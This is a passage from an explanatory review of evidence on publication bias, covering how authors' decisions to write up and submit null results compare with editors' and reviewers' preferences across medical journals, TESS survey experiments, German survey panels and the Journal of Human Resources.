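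In the example, neutral editors would accept 40% of the null papers, all of which are strong, and 25% of the positive papers, an odds ratio of 0.5 for positive versus null papers. If authors do hold back their weaker null studies, then equal acceptance rates are evidence of bias against null results. The lower limit of the pooled interval is 0.80, so it can't be true both that authors select this strongly and that editors are neutral, at least if quality affects acceptance as much as it does in the example.

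### Whether submitted null papers really are better

Senn offers several reasons to think so. Authors and reviewers are mostly the same people, and a researcher who wouldn't submit a null study is unlikely to recommend somebody else's. Senn also points to experiments in which reviewers more often rejected the null version of the same manuscript. Those results are hard to explain if reviewing is neutral, but they are easily compatible with authors choosing what to submit.

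The most direct evidence comes from Lynch and colleagues' orthopaedic study, which scored the quality of the submissions. The negative studies scored higher (p = 0.003), yet the journal was no more likely to accept them, as Senn's argument predicts. But according to van Lent and colleagues, Lynch's team found no relation between quality scores and publication. If the editors were not responding to quality, or not to the kind that the scores measured, higher scores would not have raised the negative studies' acceptance rate even without bias. At the general journals, however, Lee and colleagues found that each extra 0.1 on a two-point quality scale raised the odds of acceptance by 39%.

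Other results show no signs of selection. In the drug-trial study, positive and negative manuscripts did not differ in sample size or in how many came from several centres. At JAMA, adjustment lowered the odds ratio from 1.45, computed from the raw counts, to 1.30. If the negative trials had been better on the measured characteristics, adjustment should have raised it. Some authors may also drop null studies because they are bored with them rather than because the studies are weak, and then the null studies that journals receive wouldn't be especially good. At Johns Hopkins, for example, publication was not associated with sample size.

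Chalmers and Dickersin (2013), in *Biased under-reporting of research reflects biased under-submission more than biased editorial rejection*, replied to Senn that researchers who don't submit are still the main cause of the problem, since investigators have repeatedly said so in surveys. But they conceded that the submission studies, which found no bias among editors, can't justify confidence that there is none. That seems right, and it leaves the two sides closer than the exchange suggests. Senn's argument shows that equal acceptance rates can't rule out bias among editors, but it doesn't show that editors cause more of the bias than authors do.

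### What adjustment can and cannot fix

Statistical adjustment would solve the problem if researchers could measure everything about a paper, other than its result, that affects both submission and acceptance. In the example above, a perfect measure of strength would let them compare strong positive papers with strong null ones and recover the odds ratio of 2.0.

Adjusting for rough measures of study quality reveals much less of the penalty. Suppose 70% of strong studies and 30% of weak ones have more than 100 participants, and researchers know only whether each study exceeds that size. Adjusting for size would then give an odds ratio of about 1.1, similar to the published results, and most of the penalty would stay hidden.

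The real studies had measures of roughly this kind. Van Lent and colleagues adjusted for sample size, number of centres, registration, sponsor, the authors' region and the journal, but had no quality scores. Lee and colleagues scored quality for only 123 manuscripts, and their odds ratio for significant results isn't adjusted for those scores. Olson and colleagues included indicators of quality in their main estimate, which makes theirs the better test. Their estimate also leans furthest towards a preference for positive results.

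None of these adjustments accounts for how important or novel the question was, or how interesting readers would find the answer. Authors consider these things before they submit, and editors do too. In the JAMA meetings, 31% of the phrases that Dickersin and colleagues classified were about what they called journalism, such as a paper's importance to medicine, its interest and its strategic value to the journal. Two trials with null results could have identical sample sizes and quality scores, but one that overturns a common treatment is worth submitting to JAMA, while one that tested an obscure drug probably isn't.

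van Lent and colleagues suggest an experiment that would get around this. A journal would randomly assign incoming manuscripts either to ordinary review or to a first round in which editors and reviewers see only the introduction and methods. Null papers in the two groups would be equally good on average, in ways that researchers can measure and in ways that they can't. If more of them got through when the results were hidden, and positive papers did not gain as much, the difference would be the editors' and reviewers' doing. No journal had adopted such a two-stage review when they wrote in 2014.

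## Survey experiments funded by the TESS programme

Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme supported by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments for researchers free of charge. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary part of a questionnaire, such as a picture or the wording of a question, and compare the answers of people who saw different versions. Journals' files can't show whether authors submit only their better papers with null results, but TESS's records come closer to showing this because reviewers judge every study before it has a result.

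According to *Knowledge Production Processes* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2023), applicants send TESS a five-page proposal, which two other scholars usually review. If TESS accepts the proposal, a survey company puts the questions to a representative sample of American adults. TESS keeps a public archive of the studies it has run.

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used the TESS archive to examine unpublished research, because it lists every study, published or not. Since 2010 TESS had accepted only 22.9% of proposals, so the unpublished studies aren't simply the ones with bad designs. TESS also requires enough respondents to give a study a good chance of detecting the hypothesized effect, which makes a null result harder to blame on a small sample. One company, using one method of recruiting respondents, ran nearly all of the experiments,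 a uniformity the medical cohorts lacked.

Reviewing the proposals doesn't make the studies equally good. A design can fail in ways no reviewer foresaw, and some questions are interesting only if the answer is yes.

### What happened to the experiments

The archive held 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012, including 113 in political science, 60 in psychology and 36 in sociology. Franco and colleagues searched for papers online, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they had found none. They excluded 7 studies published as book chapters and 21 whose results or publication status they could not determine, which left 221.

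A study's results counted as strong if statistical tests supported all or most of its hypotheses, null if all or most were unsupported, and mixed otherwise. Of the studies, 41% had strong results, 37% mixed and 22% null.

| | Strong | Mixed | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 91 | 82 | 48 |
| Written up | 87 (96%) | 72 (88%) | 17 (35%) |
| Published | 56 (62%) | 40 (49%) | 10 (21%) |
| Published, as a share of those written up | 64% | 56% | 59% |
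| Published in a top journal | 21 | 9 | 5 |

Researchers wrote up nearly all of their strong results and about a third of their null ones. Once written up, strong and null results had a similar chance of publication.

These counts fit the stage ratios, except that submission and acceptance are merged into one step. The write-up ratio for strong against null results is 2.70, and the ratio for the step from written paper to publication is 1.09, which makes 2.95 overall. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which gives a way to divide up the bias:

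ln 2.70 / (ln 2.70 + ln 1.09) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.09) ≈ 0.92

About nine-tenths of the gap in publication rates between strong and null results arose before there was a paper to submit. If researchers had written up null results as often as strong ones, and journals had still published 59% of the null papers, 27 null studies would have been published instead of 10. If researchers had still written only 17 null papers, but journals had published them at the same rate as papers with strong results, 11 would have been published.

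The nine-tenths figure applies only to the contrast between strong and null results. Researchers wrote up most of their mixed results, and the gap between mixed and strong results arose slightly more after write-up (a ratio of 1.16) than before it (1.09). That difference could easily be due to chance, but journals may still have disfavoured mixed results even if they were neutral about null ones.

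### What 17 null papers can show

Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between results and publication among the studies that researchers wrote up, but with only 17 null papers, they were unlikely to detect one. Strong papers were 1.09 times as likely to be published as null papers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.71 to 1.68, which includes JAMA's acceptance ratio of 1.36. Even if journals had published only 7 of the 17 null papers, the difference from strong papers would not have been significant at the usual threshold.

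Senn's objection to the medical journal studies applies here too, perhaps more strongly. Researchers dropped almost two-thirds of their null studies and presumably kept those with the best prospects. Half of the 10 published null papers appeared in top journals, compared with 21 of the 56 papers with strong results. Ten papers is a very small sample, but we would expect this pattern if the null papers were unusually good.

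A simple count avoids part of this problem, as it did for the Johns Hopkins cohort. If null studies had been published at the same rate as studies with strong results, about 30 of the 48 would have been published, roughly 20 more than were. Only 7 null studies were written up but not published. Even if journals rejected all 7 because of their results, that would explain only about a third of the gap. The other missing studies were never written up, so journals could not have rejected them.

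The true number of rejections may be lower than 7, because a study counted as "written" if its authors had prepared a paper for a conference or a journal, and some conference papers never go to a journal. Franco and colleagues conclude that authors "do not write up and submit null findings", but they measured only whether authors wrote up their findings, not whether they submitted them.

Missing data don't seem to be a serious problem. The excluded studies included 6 that nobody had written up and whose results were unknown, and 12 for which Franco and colleagues knew neither the result nor whether anyone had written it up. If all 18 had produced strong results that nobody wrote up, the write-up rate for strong results would fall from 96% to 80%, still more than twice the rate for null results. Null results also remained less likely to be written up after adjustment for the researchers' publication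 records, their discipline and the date of the study.

### Who decided that a result was null

Franco and colleagues classified the experiments from their abstracts, descriptions of tables and figures, and conclusions, without reanalysing the data. They did so partly because the original proposals weren't public, so they often couldn't tell which comparisons the researchers had planned. They also argued that authors' decisions depend on how the authors see their own results. In slides from a December 2014 talk, they reported about 90% agreement between their independent classifications.

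For studies without a paper, they had to rely on emails from the researchers or descriptions on the TESS website.

 

Writing a paper can to some extent turn a null result into a mixed one, because a researcher who writes a paper has searched the data for something to report, while one who gives up sends a two-line summary. This would exaggerate the write-up ratio. One paper in the mixed group found that a candidate's race and skin colour had no overall effect on how people voted, but a large effect on how white respondents saw the opposing candidate. If its author had stopped after the first finding, there would have been no paper, and the study might well have counted as null.

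One check is to combine the studies with null and mixed results. Researchers wrote up 89 of these 130 studies (68%), compared with 96% of those with strong results. The write-up ratio falls to 1.40 and the ratio for the later step rises to 1.15, so the share of the gap that arises before write-up drops from 92% to 71%, which is still most of it. In their own sensitivity analysis, Franco and colleagues also found that the pattern held even with unrealistically high rates of misclassification.

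### What the published articles left out

A paper can look strong because its authors left out the parts of the experiment that failed. TESS posts its questionnaires, so the same team could compare what researchers asked with what they reported. Because TESS limits the number of questions, researchers probably intend to analyse the answers to the ones they include.

*Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2015) found that 30% of papers reported fewer experimental conditions than the questionnaire contained, and roughly 60% reported fewer outcomes. The average questionnaire had 8.7 outcome questions, and the average article mentioned 5.5. If a treatment has no effect and the outcomes are independent, a study with nine outcomes has a 37% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Readers can't adjust for this when they see only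 some of the outcomes.

The appendix to *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments* uses as its worked example an article that Malhotra himself co-wrote on how the threat of terrorism affects political opinions. The questionnaire had four conditions. A control group read nothing about the threat, a second group read a numerical probability of an attack, and the other two saw the government's colour-coded warning, one at yellow and one at red. The article reported only the first two groups and only 4 of the 11 outcomes.

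Leaving conditions or outcomes out of a paper does little harm unless the choice depends on the results. *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments*, by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, tested whether it did in TESS psychology studies. Of 32 published papers, only 8 reported every condition and outcome. For 17 of the others, the team ran the missing tests and compared them with the published ones. About two-thirds of the reported tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with about a quarter of the unreported ones. The median p-value was 0.02 for reported tests and 0.35 for unreported tests, and the reported effects were about twice as large.

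The stage ratios don't capture this selection, because each paper counts once no matter how much of the experiment it reports. The comparisons also don't show who made the selection. Authors may have dropped the weak outcomes before submission, but reviewers and editors also ask for shorter and tidier papers. Distinguishing these explanations would require the manuscripts as first submitted.

### What the researchers wrote back

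In 31 studies, the researchers found null results and wrote no paper. Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed emails from these researchers, so the replies probably cover most of the studies.

Fifteen of the researchers had abandoned the project because they thought a null result could not be published, even when they found it interesting. One blamed "the discipline's strong preference for p < .05". Nine had given priority to other work, though some still hoped to return to the study. The remaining two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit.

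Those last two cases are worse than an ordinary file drawer because, in each, the larger and more representative experiment went unpublished while a smaller one with the desired result was published. The table lists each case only as a null study that nobody wrote up.

The email that prompted these replies described the project as a meta-analysis of survey experiments. It asked whether a paper existed and, if not, what the experiment had found, but it didn't ask why there was no paper. The researchers therefore volunteered their reasons, which makes it less likely that the question suggested the answer. It also means that nobody gave a complete list, and a researcher who mentioned rejection may also have lost interest. If the fifteen described their reasons accurately, most of these researchers acted on how they expected journals to respond, and none had tested that expectation by submitting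 the study.

### A later audit that separates writing from submitting

Moniz and colleagues followed up the next set of TESS proposals, from October 2012 to January 2018. In the summer of 2020 they asked the applicants what had become of each proposal, and got answers for 544 of 794 (69%). They asked separately whether applicants had written a paper, submitted it and published it. They also included applicants whom TESS had rejected. Many of these had run their experiments anyway, mostly on cheap online samples.

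| | Funded by TESS: significant | Funded by TESS: not significant | Ratio | Turned down: significant | Turned down: not significant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written up | 56 of 61 (92%) | 33 of 46 (72%) | 1.28 | 148 of 171 (87%) | 57 of 97 (59%) | 1.47 |
| Submitted | 56 of 56 (100%) | 26 of 33 (79%) | 1.27 | 136 of 148 (92%) | 44 of 57 (77%) | 1.19 |
| Published | 46 of 56 (82%) | 21 of 26 (81%) | 1.02 | 98 of 136 (72%) | 35 of 44 (80%) | 0.91 |
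| Overall | 46 of 61 (75%) | 21 of 46 (46%) | 1.65 | 98 of 171 (57%) | 35 of 97 (36%) | 1.59 |

Among the funded studies, failure to submit a finished paper mattered about as much as failure to write one. The earlier audit could not have detected this, so its ratio of 1.09 after write-up may partly reflect reluctance to submit.

The acceptance figures are more informative than those from a single journal because they cover publication anywhere, including after a rejection. Across the two groups combined, journals published 75% of the submitted papers with significant results and 80% of those without. The ratio of these rates is 0.94, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.81 to 1.08, so a preference for significant results as large as the one estimated at JAMA, where the ratio was 1.36, looks unlikely in this field.

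Moniz and colleagues suggest that journals may even favour null results. They point out that among applicants whom TESS had turned down, 22% of all significant studies were submitted but not published, compared with 9% of null ones, a statistically significant difference. But researchers submitted far fewer of their null studies, so journals had fewer to reject. Of the submitted studies, 28% of the significant ones and 20% of the null ones remained unpublished, a difference that chance could easily explain.

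Senn's objection applies to these acceptance rates too, but the number of rejections again limits how much of the bias journals could have caused directly. If the funded null studies had been published at the same rate as those with significant results, about 14 more would have appeared. Only 5 null studies were submitted but unpublished, and some of those may still have been under review.

### Whether the file drawer has shrunk

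The share of null TESS studies that nobody wrote up fell from 65% to 28% between the two audits. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025) conclude in the published version of their audit, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, that the tendency not to write up null results is much weaker than it was. In their working paper, they credit the open science movement and say the 2014 audit, which drew a lot of attention, probably helped too.

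The two audits sorted results differently, though. Moniz and colleagues had no mixed category. They recorded only whether the result for the main hypothesis was statistically significant, and they counted 43% of the funded studies as null, twice the share in the earlier audit. Some of these would presumably have been classed as mixed in the earlier audit, and researchers wrote up most of their mixed results.

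A rough correction is to move 47 of the 82 mixed studies in the first audit into the null group, which brings that audit's share of null results to 43% as well. If those 47 were typical of the mixed studies, researchers left about 39% of null results unwritten in the earlier period, and the fall to 28% is much smaller. The overall publication ratio barely changes, from 1.67 in the earlier period to 1.65 in the later one. This correction may go too far, since more experiments may really have produced null results after 2012, but comparing 65% with 28% almost certainly overstates the improvement.

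### Two German survey panels

*The Tip of the Iceberg?* (Poppa, Nießen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar audit of 178 studies that ran in two German national survey panels, the GESIS Panel and SOEP-IS. After more than six years on average, 44% of the studies had produced a journal article, 12% had produced only reports or other informal publications, and 44% had produced nothing. The audit compared proposals with publications and did not establish what the unpublished studies had found, so its figures can't be used to calculate a write-up ratio.

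In *(Un)Published*, Poppa (2025) reports that researchers published only 30% of the hypotheses in their proposals, and that more than 80% of the hypotheses in the resulting publications were new. The data supported 73% of the new hypotheses and 80% of the original ones that were published. Researchers may have looked at the data first and then written the new hypotheses to match, a practice known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), but if that were the whole explanation, the data should have supported the new hypotheses more often than the original ones. Poppa suggests that researchers had already filtered out the original hypotheses that failed.

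A companion study of the same panels linked experimental designs and preregistration to a lower risk of publication bias, according to GESIS's *Two new preprints shed light on publication bias in science*. TESS runs only experiments, so selection may be stronger in non-experimental survey research, where researchers can test many more relationships in a large dataset.

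## Economics papers submitted to the Journal of Human Resources

Brodeur and colleagues obtained the editorial files of the *Journal of Human Resources* (JHR), a selective economics journal, so they could look separately at what authors submitted, what editors rejected without sending to reviewers, what reviewers recommended and how accepted papers changed before publication. The TESS audits followed authors' decisions closely but have little information on how journals handled the papers, and most of the medical studies recorded only whether a journal accepted a manuscript.

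### The sample

From 2013 to 2018, JHR's editors desk-rejected 2,365 submissions, rejected another 1,018 after review and accepted 223. Brodeur and colleagues took all the accepted papers and a random 250 from each group of rejections. They kept papers that estimated a causal effect with an experiment or with one of three methods that try to imitate an experiment using observational data (difference-in-differences, instrumental variables and regression discontinuity). That left 171 desk rejections, 210 rejections after review and 162 accepted papers. They coded both the first and final drafts of each accepted paper, so their 705 manuscripts come from 543 papers.

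They collected 20,206 test statistics from the papers' main tables, ignoring robustness checks and control variables. A typical paper supplied 20 to 30. In most comparisons, they weighted the statistics to give each paper equal influence, however many estimates it contained.

A drug trial usually has one primary outcome, so it is easy to call positive or negative. An economics paper with 25 main estimates is much harder to label, and Brodeur and colleagues didn't try. They therefore had no acceptance rate for null papers to compare with JAMA's, and instead examined how test statistics bunch near the thresholds for statistical significance.

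### How to measure bunching

The main tool is the caliper test, which Gerber and Malhotra applied to political science and sociology journals in 2008. It measures what share of the test statistics in a narrow window around a threshold fall on the significant side. For the 5% threshold of 1.96, Brodeur and colleagues used a window from 1.66 to 2.26. Economists also report significance at the 10% level, where the threshold is about 1.645 and the window runs from 1.35 to 1.95.

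In a window this narrow, roughly half the results should fall on each side of the threshold by chance. If 60% of the near-threshold results in one group of papers are significant and only 46% in another, bunching is 14 percentage points greater in the first group. A regression can then test whether the gap persists among papers with the same editor, the same method and similar authors.

This test best detects the small adjustments Cai and colleagues describe, which move a result just past the threshold. If a researcher abandons a study with an estimate near zero, that study appears in neither window.

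### Submissions already bunch

The test statistics in first submissions form two humps, one below 1 and the other around the 5% threshold. About 51% are significant at the 10% level, 42% at the 5% level and 28% at the 1% level. Brodeur and colleagues compare this distribution with one from papers that 25 leading economics journals published in 2015 and 2018. The two look similar, except that the submissions bunch somewhat more just past the 10% threshold. Since the pattern was already there when the papers arrived, JHR's editors and reviewers can't have caused it.

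Rounding makes the formal tests for p-hacking less reliable than the visual evidence. If a paper reports an effect of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010, the test statistic is exactly 2 and the p-value is 0.0455, but the unrounded numbers could give a test statistic anywhere from 1.86 to 2.16. The data contain 232 test statistics of exactly 2. Software assigns significance stars from the unrounded numbers, and Brodeur and colleagues could check the stars for 220 of these results. Of those, 61 had only one star, which usually means significance at the 10% level, and 17 had none, so about a third probably weren't significant at the 5% level.

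One of the tests compares the number of p-values between 0.045 and 0.050 with the number between 0.040 and 0.045. Without p-hacking, the range closer to the 0.05 threshold should not contain more p-values. In the submissions it contained far more (p < 0.001), but it also includes the p-value for a test statistic of exactly 2, which rounding can produce. When Brodeur and colleagues replaced each printed number with a random one that would round to it, the p-value of this test rose to 0.98. Six of their seven tests found signs of p-hacking in the submissions before this correction, and only one did afterward.

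That doesn't rule out self-selection by authors, since random redrawing also blurs any real bunching. The broad hump around the thresholds remains after the correction. But the evidence that submissions bunch now comes mostly from the shape of their distribution and its similarity to that of published papers, and much less from the formal tests. Comparisons between groups of papers are more reliable, because rounding affects accepted and rejected papers alike.

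The amount of bunching also depends on the method. Near the 5% threshold, results from difference-in-differences submissions were 15.5 percentage points more likely to be significant than results from regression discontinuity submissions. The 25-journal study had found a similar difference in published papers, and Brodeur and colleagues reason that peer review can't be the source of a difference that already exists at submission. The finding is tentative, though, because *Methods matter*, a reply to critics of the 25-journal study, accepts that correcting for rounding shrinks the bunching of difference-in-differences papers at the 5% level.

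### What editors and reviewers did

The table shows the gap in bunching between groups of papers, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means the group named first bunches more. The adjusted figures control for the handling editor, the paper's method and the authors' characteristics, and those for recommendations also control for the reviewer's characteristics.

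| Comparison | 10% level, raw | 10% level, adjusted | 5% level, raw | 5% level, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk-rejected v. sent to review | +14.2 (4.2) | +11.9 (4.8) | −0.2 (4.5) | +2.2 (4.7) |
| Weakly positive v. negative recommendation | +4.9 (3.6) | +3.9 (2.8) | +6.0 (3.6) | +5.3 (3.1) |
| Strongly positive v. negative recommendation | +5.3 (5.1) | +4.6 (4.3) | +9.1 (5.8) | +8.3 (5.0) |
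| First v. final draft of accepted papers | +1.4 (4.4) | +1.0 (3.8) | +2.4 (4.8) | +2.7 (3.9) |
| Accepted (final draft) v. all rejected | −6.0 (3.9) | −1.3 (4.0) | +4.5 (4.4) | 0.0 (3.9) |

Editors were more likely to desk-reject papers whose results just reached significance at the 10% level, the opposite of what one would expect if they favored marginally significant results. This gap is the only one in the table more than twice its standard error. It hardly changes when Brodeur and colleagues drop coarsely rounded numbers, but in a window half as wide it falls to about 8 points and is no longer significant.

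Editors may have rejected p-hacked papers without spotting the p-hacking, if they rejected weak papers and weak papers are more often p-hacked. Desk-rejected papers were more likely than accepted papers to have a single author (39% against 25%) and much less likely to have an author who had published in a top-five economics journal (12% against 31%). Adjusting for such characteristics removes only a little of the gap in p-hacking, but an editor who reads a paper notices much that these variables don't measure.

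Brodeur and colleagues report no link between desk rejection and bunching at the 1% level, but their appendix shows that desk-rejected papers bunched more at that level, by 10.4 points (standard error 4.9) in the wider window and about 15 points in the narrower one. After adjustment, the gap in the wider window shrinks to 6.9 points and is no longer significant. If anything, editors' tendency to reject papers that bunch may extend beyond the 10% level.

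Reviewers leaned the other way. The more they liked a paper, the more its results tended to sit just past a significance threshold, especially the 5% one. But the evidence for this is thin. The adjusted gaps at the 5% threshold, 5.3 points for weakly positive recommendations and 8.3 for strongly positive ones, are barely significant at the 10% level. Without the coarsely rounded numbers, the first gap vanishes (−0.1 points) and the second falls to 5.1, with a standard error of 6.0. The evidence is stronger in a wider window around the 10% threshold, where the gap for strongly positive recommendations is 8.7 points, more than twice its standard error. Reviewers probably favour significant results somewhat, but these data are too imprecise to show by how much.

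Final drafts had very slightly less bunching just above the significance thresholds than first drafts. If reviewers had pressed authors to make their results significant, there should have been more. However, Brodeur and colleagues coded only the main estimates, so they would have missed changes in robustness checks, which authors tend to add in response to reviewers.

### How opposite preferences can cancel out

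Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers whose main result is just significant and 1,000 whose main result just misses significance. The editor is wary of marginal results, and the reviewers like them.

| Stage | Just significant | Just short of significance | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Sent to review | 300 (30%) | 400 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Accepted after review | 60 (20%) | 60 (15%) | 1.33 |
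| Accepted overall | 6% | 6% | 1 |

A comparison of only submissions and publications would make this journal look neutral, because its reviewers and editor have opposite biases that cancel out. Reforming only one stage would upset that balance. If the reviewers ignored significance and accepted 15% of both kinds of paper, the journal would print 45 just-significant papers and 60 of the others. Brodeur and colleagues recommend that editors tell reviewers to disregard significance, as health economics editors have done in a joint statement. In this invented journal, the editor would also have to stop marking down marginal results.

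At JHR, the desk decisions and the reviewers' preference offset each other less neatly, because the desk effect is at the 10% level and the reviewers' preference shows mainly at the 5% level. At the 10% level, the desk decision has the larger effect, and accepted papers bunched 6 points less than rejected ones before adjustment. At the 5% level, editors had no visible preference at the desk to offset the reviewers', yet the overall gap was only 4.5 points, and it disappears after adjustment. Reviewers only make recommendations, which editors may discount.

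The overall comparison also gives desk rejections too little weight. They made up about 70% of JHR's rejections but only 45% of the rejected papers in the sample, and the weights that Brodeur and colleagues describe don't correct for this. After allowing for papers with unsuitable methods, their share should be about 65%. A rough recalculation from the raw gaps using that share gives about 9 points less bunching in accepted papers than in rejected ones at the 10% level, instead of 6. This suggests that the journal screens out marginal results a little better than the published figure implies.

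It helps to put the overall result on the same scale as the medical studies. The odds ratio for significance among accepted and rejected papers is the same number as the odds ratio for acceptance among significant and insignificant results. When about half the results in a window are significant, its logarithm is roughly four times the gap:

ln(odds ratio) ≈ gap / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4 × gap

The adjusted gap of 0.0 at the 5% level corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.00. The gap's standard error of 0.039 gives that ratio a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 1.36. The eight medical journals in van Lent and colleagues' study had the same central estimate with a wider interval, and JAMA's estimate of 1.30 falls inside JHR's interval. So JHR's files are good evidence against a strong preference for results that just reach significance, but they can't exclude a moderate one.

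### Where the rejected papers went

If other journals favoured significant results and JHR did not, they would select for significance among the papers JHR rejected. Brodeur and colleagues searched for all the rejected papers in the sample and found that 58% of desk-rejected papers and 60% of those rejected after review had been published elsewhere, most often in *Economics of Education Review*.

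The papers that were never published did not lack significant results. After adjustment, their near-threshold results were 10.0 points more likely to pass the 5% threshold (standard error 4.5) and 7.2 points less likely to pass the 10% threshold (standard error 4.3). Both gaps may well come from a single shortage of test statistics around 1.8, which count as significant in the 10% window but not in the 5% window. Excluding coarsely rounded numbers also reduces the gap at the 5% level to 8.0 points (standard error 5.5).

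Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the results don't fit the idea of a "graveyard" of null papers that journals refuse to print. That seems fair for papers their authors thought worth sending to a good journal, but the sample could not include null papers that were never submitted anywhere.

### How much one journal's files can settle

Economists seldom submit a paper to JHR first. They tend to start with higher-ranked journals, and the one they most often tried before JHR was the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*. Earlier editors and reviewers could therefore have partly caused the bunching in "initial" submissions.

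Brodeur and colleagues answer that if earlier journals had favoured marginally significant papers, they would have accepted more of them, leaving too few for JHR. They are right about the direction, but the effect would be small. Suppose an earlier journal received 100 just-significant papers and 100 that fell just short. If it accepted 10% of the first group and 5% of the second, it would reject 90 and 95, so the mix available to JHR would barely change. Selection by earlier journals therefore can't have created the bunching of just-significant results or hidden much of it.

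Reviewers at other journals might also have prompted authors to change their estimates before submitting to JHR, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge it and have no data on the versions sent to those journals. The best evidence against it is indirect. The main estimates barely changed when JHR's own reviewers asked for revisions, and there is no obvious reason why comments attached to a rejection would have changed them more.

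A bigger limitation is that the caliper test covers only results near a threshold. An editor could reject every paper whose main test statistic was below 1, and no caliper comparison would detect it. The file-drawer question is mostly about these null results. Brodeur and colleagues' finding that peer review has little effect on bunching doesn't establish that JHR treats clear null results as favorably as clear positive ones. They call their evidence descriptive because papers with marginal results may differ from other papers in unmeasured ways.

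JHR's submissions are similar to the papers in 25 leading journals, which suggests that JHR is not unusual. But it accepts about 6% of submissions, and the pattern might well differ at a less selective journal.

### The reproduction

De Gendre and Salamanca (2025), in *Reproduction Report on "Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias"*, reran the analysis and mostly got the same numbers. The main results held when they removed small amounts of data at random or changed the width of the windows. But the results were sensitive to removing the papers that contributed many estimates, to some modelling choices in the tests for a jump at the threshold, and to variations of the tests that should in principle have been equivalent.

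De Gendre and Salamanca also formally tested the main hypotheses. Their tests supported the original claims that desk-rejected papers bunch more than those sent to review and that first and final drafts look alike. They do not list the reviewers' preference for significant results among the claims their tests supported. Together with the rounding problem, this makes that preference the weakest of the findings about JHR, and it is also the only one that points to bias inside the journal.

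De Gendre and Salamanca conclude that, desk rejections aside, peer review doesn't seem to affect p-hacking or publication bias. The original team, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2026), welcomed the report. In *Response to de Gendre and Salamanca's Comment*, they clarify a minor point about sample sizes and note that the confidentiality of the editorial files restricted what they could share. The reproduction therefore weakens the evidence that reviewers cause publication bias, while the evidence that authors do is about as strong as before.

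### What economists said they had done

Journal files don't show what economists do before submitting a paper, so Brodeur and colleagues also surveyed economists about this. In early 2021 they invited 561 authors who had published a paper using one of the same four methods in a top-25 journal in 2018. Only 143 completed the anonymous survey, and 47 of them had submitted to JHR in the previous five years.

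| In the past five years, at least once | All respondents (143) | Submitted to JHR (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped a study after finding null results | 30% | 36% |
| Held back a paper after finding null results | 27% | 34% |
| Reported only some of the outcomes explored | 46% | 62% |
| Reported only some of the analyses or experiments | 45% | 60% |
| Changed the hypothesis to fit the results better | 24% | 36% |
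| Chose explanatory variables after seeing the results | 24% | 34% |
| Excluded or recategorised data after seeing the effect | 17% | 28% |
| Gathered more data after analysing what they had | 26% | 34% |

Respondents who had submitted to JHR admitted to each item on the list more often than the full sample did, as did those who had submitted to some of the other journals. Brodeur and colleagues regard the answers as broadly consistent across journals. With 47 people, a six-point difference is weak evidence that the groups differ.

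These figures are probably too low, because people underreport behaviour they aren't proud of, even anonymously. They also don't measure how much research goes missing. An economist who dropped one of ten studies in five years counts the same as one who dropped five, so we can't use the survey to calculate a write-up ratio like the one from the TESS audits. Not every practice on the list is wrong, either, since a paper may report only half of its outcomes to save space.

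The survey also asked economists to rate how much statistical significance matters to editors and reviewers on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average answer was 8. Economists who rated it one point higher were 8 percentage points more likely to have stopped a study or held back a paper after a null result (p = 0.02). That fits with the TESS researchers who gave up on null results because they thought no journal would take them. The causation could also run the other way, if people who have dropped a study find it comforting to believe that it had no chance of being published.

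Senn argues that the null papers journals receive are unusually good, and so suspects that equal acceptance rates for null and positive papers hide bias against null results. Brodeur and colleagues found some signs, though imprecise ones, that economists with more publications were more likely to have dropped a null result. They infer that the better null papers are the ones that go missing. If so, equal acceptance rates would instead hide leniency towards null results. But productive economists run more studies, and so have more null results to drop. A question about whether someone has ever dropped a null result in five years can't separate the two explanations.

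Brodeur and colleagues conclude that many economists hold a false belief about how strongly editors and reviewers prefer significant results. Their evidence is too weak to call the belief false. Reviewers in their own data lean towards significant results, although that finding is shaky, and the caliper test doesn't cover papers that find no effect. As they point out, a causal test would need two sets of papers that are identical except for statistical significance. Journals don't receive such papers, but researchers can write them for experiments, and they measure the null result penalty this way.

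## Experiments that change only a paper's result

To measure the null result penalty, researchers write two versions of a single paper, one with a positive result and one with a null result, and randomly assign each reader one version. Both groups judge the same question, methods and prose, so if one group is harsher than chance would explain, the result must be the reason.

A journal's acceptance rates can't isolate the reader's reaction like this, because its null papers may also be better or worse than its positive ones:

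gap in journal records = null result penalty + difference between the papers

The penalty is how much more often the journal would have accepted its null papers if their results had been positive. The second term is the acceptance rate of its actual positive papers minus the rate the null papers would have had with positive results. At the invented journal in the illustration of Senn's argument, the penalty was 15 percentage points and the second term was −15, so the records showed no gap in acceptance rates. Random assignment removes the second term because both groups read the same paper except for the result.

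### Fabricated papers and real reviewers

Mahoney (1977) apparently ran the first experiment of this kind, reported in *Publication Prejudices*. Boudreau writes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that 67 referees each reviewed one of five versions of a psychology paper with the same introduction and methods, and that they gave higher scores when the results supported the paper's hypothesis. Mahoney had also planted a contradiction in the text. About 71% of referees noticed it when the results went against the hypothesis, but only 31% did when the results supported it. Boudreau objects that 67 reviews across five versions are too few, especially since referees who read the same version often disagreed. Mahoney also compared results that supported the hypothesis with results that contradicted it, which is not quite the same as comparing positive results with null ones.

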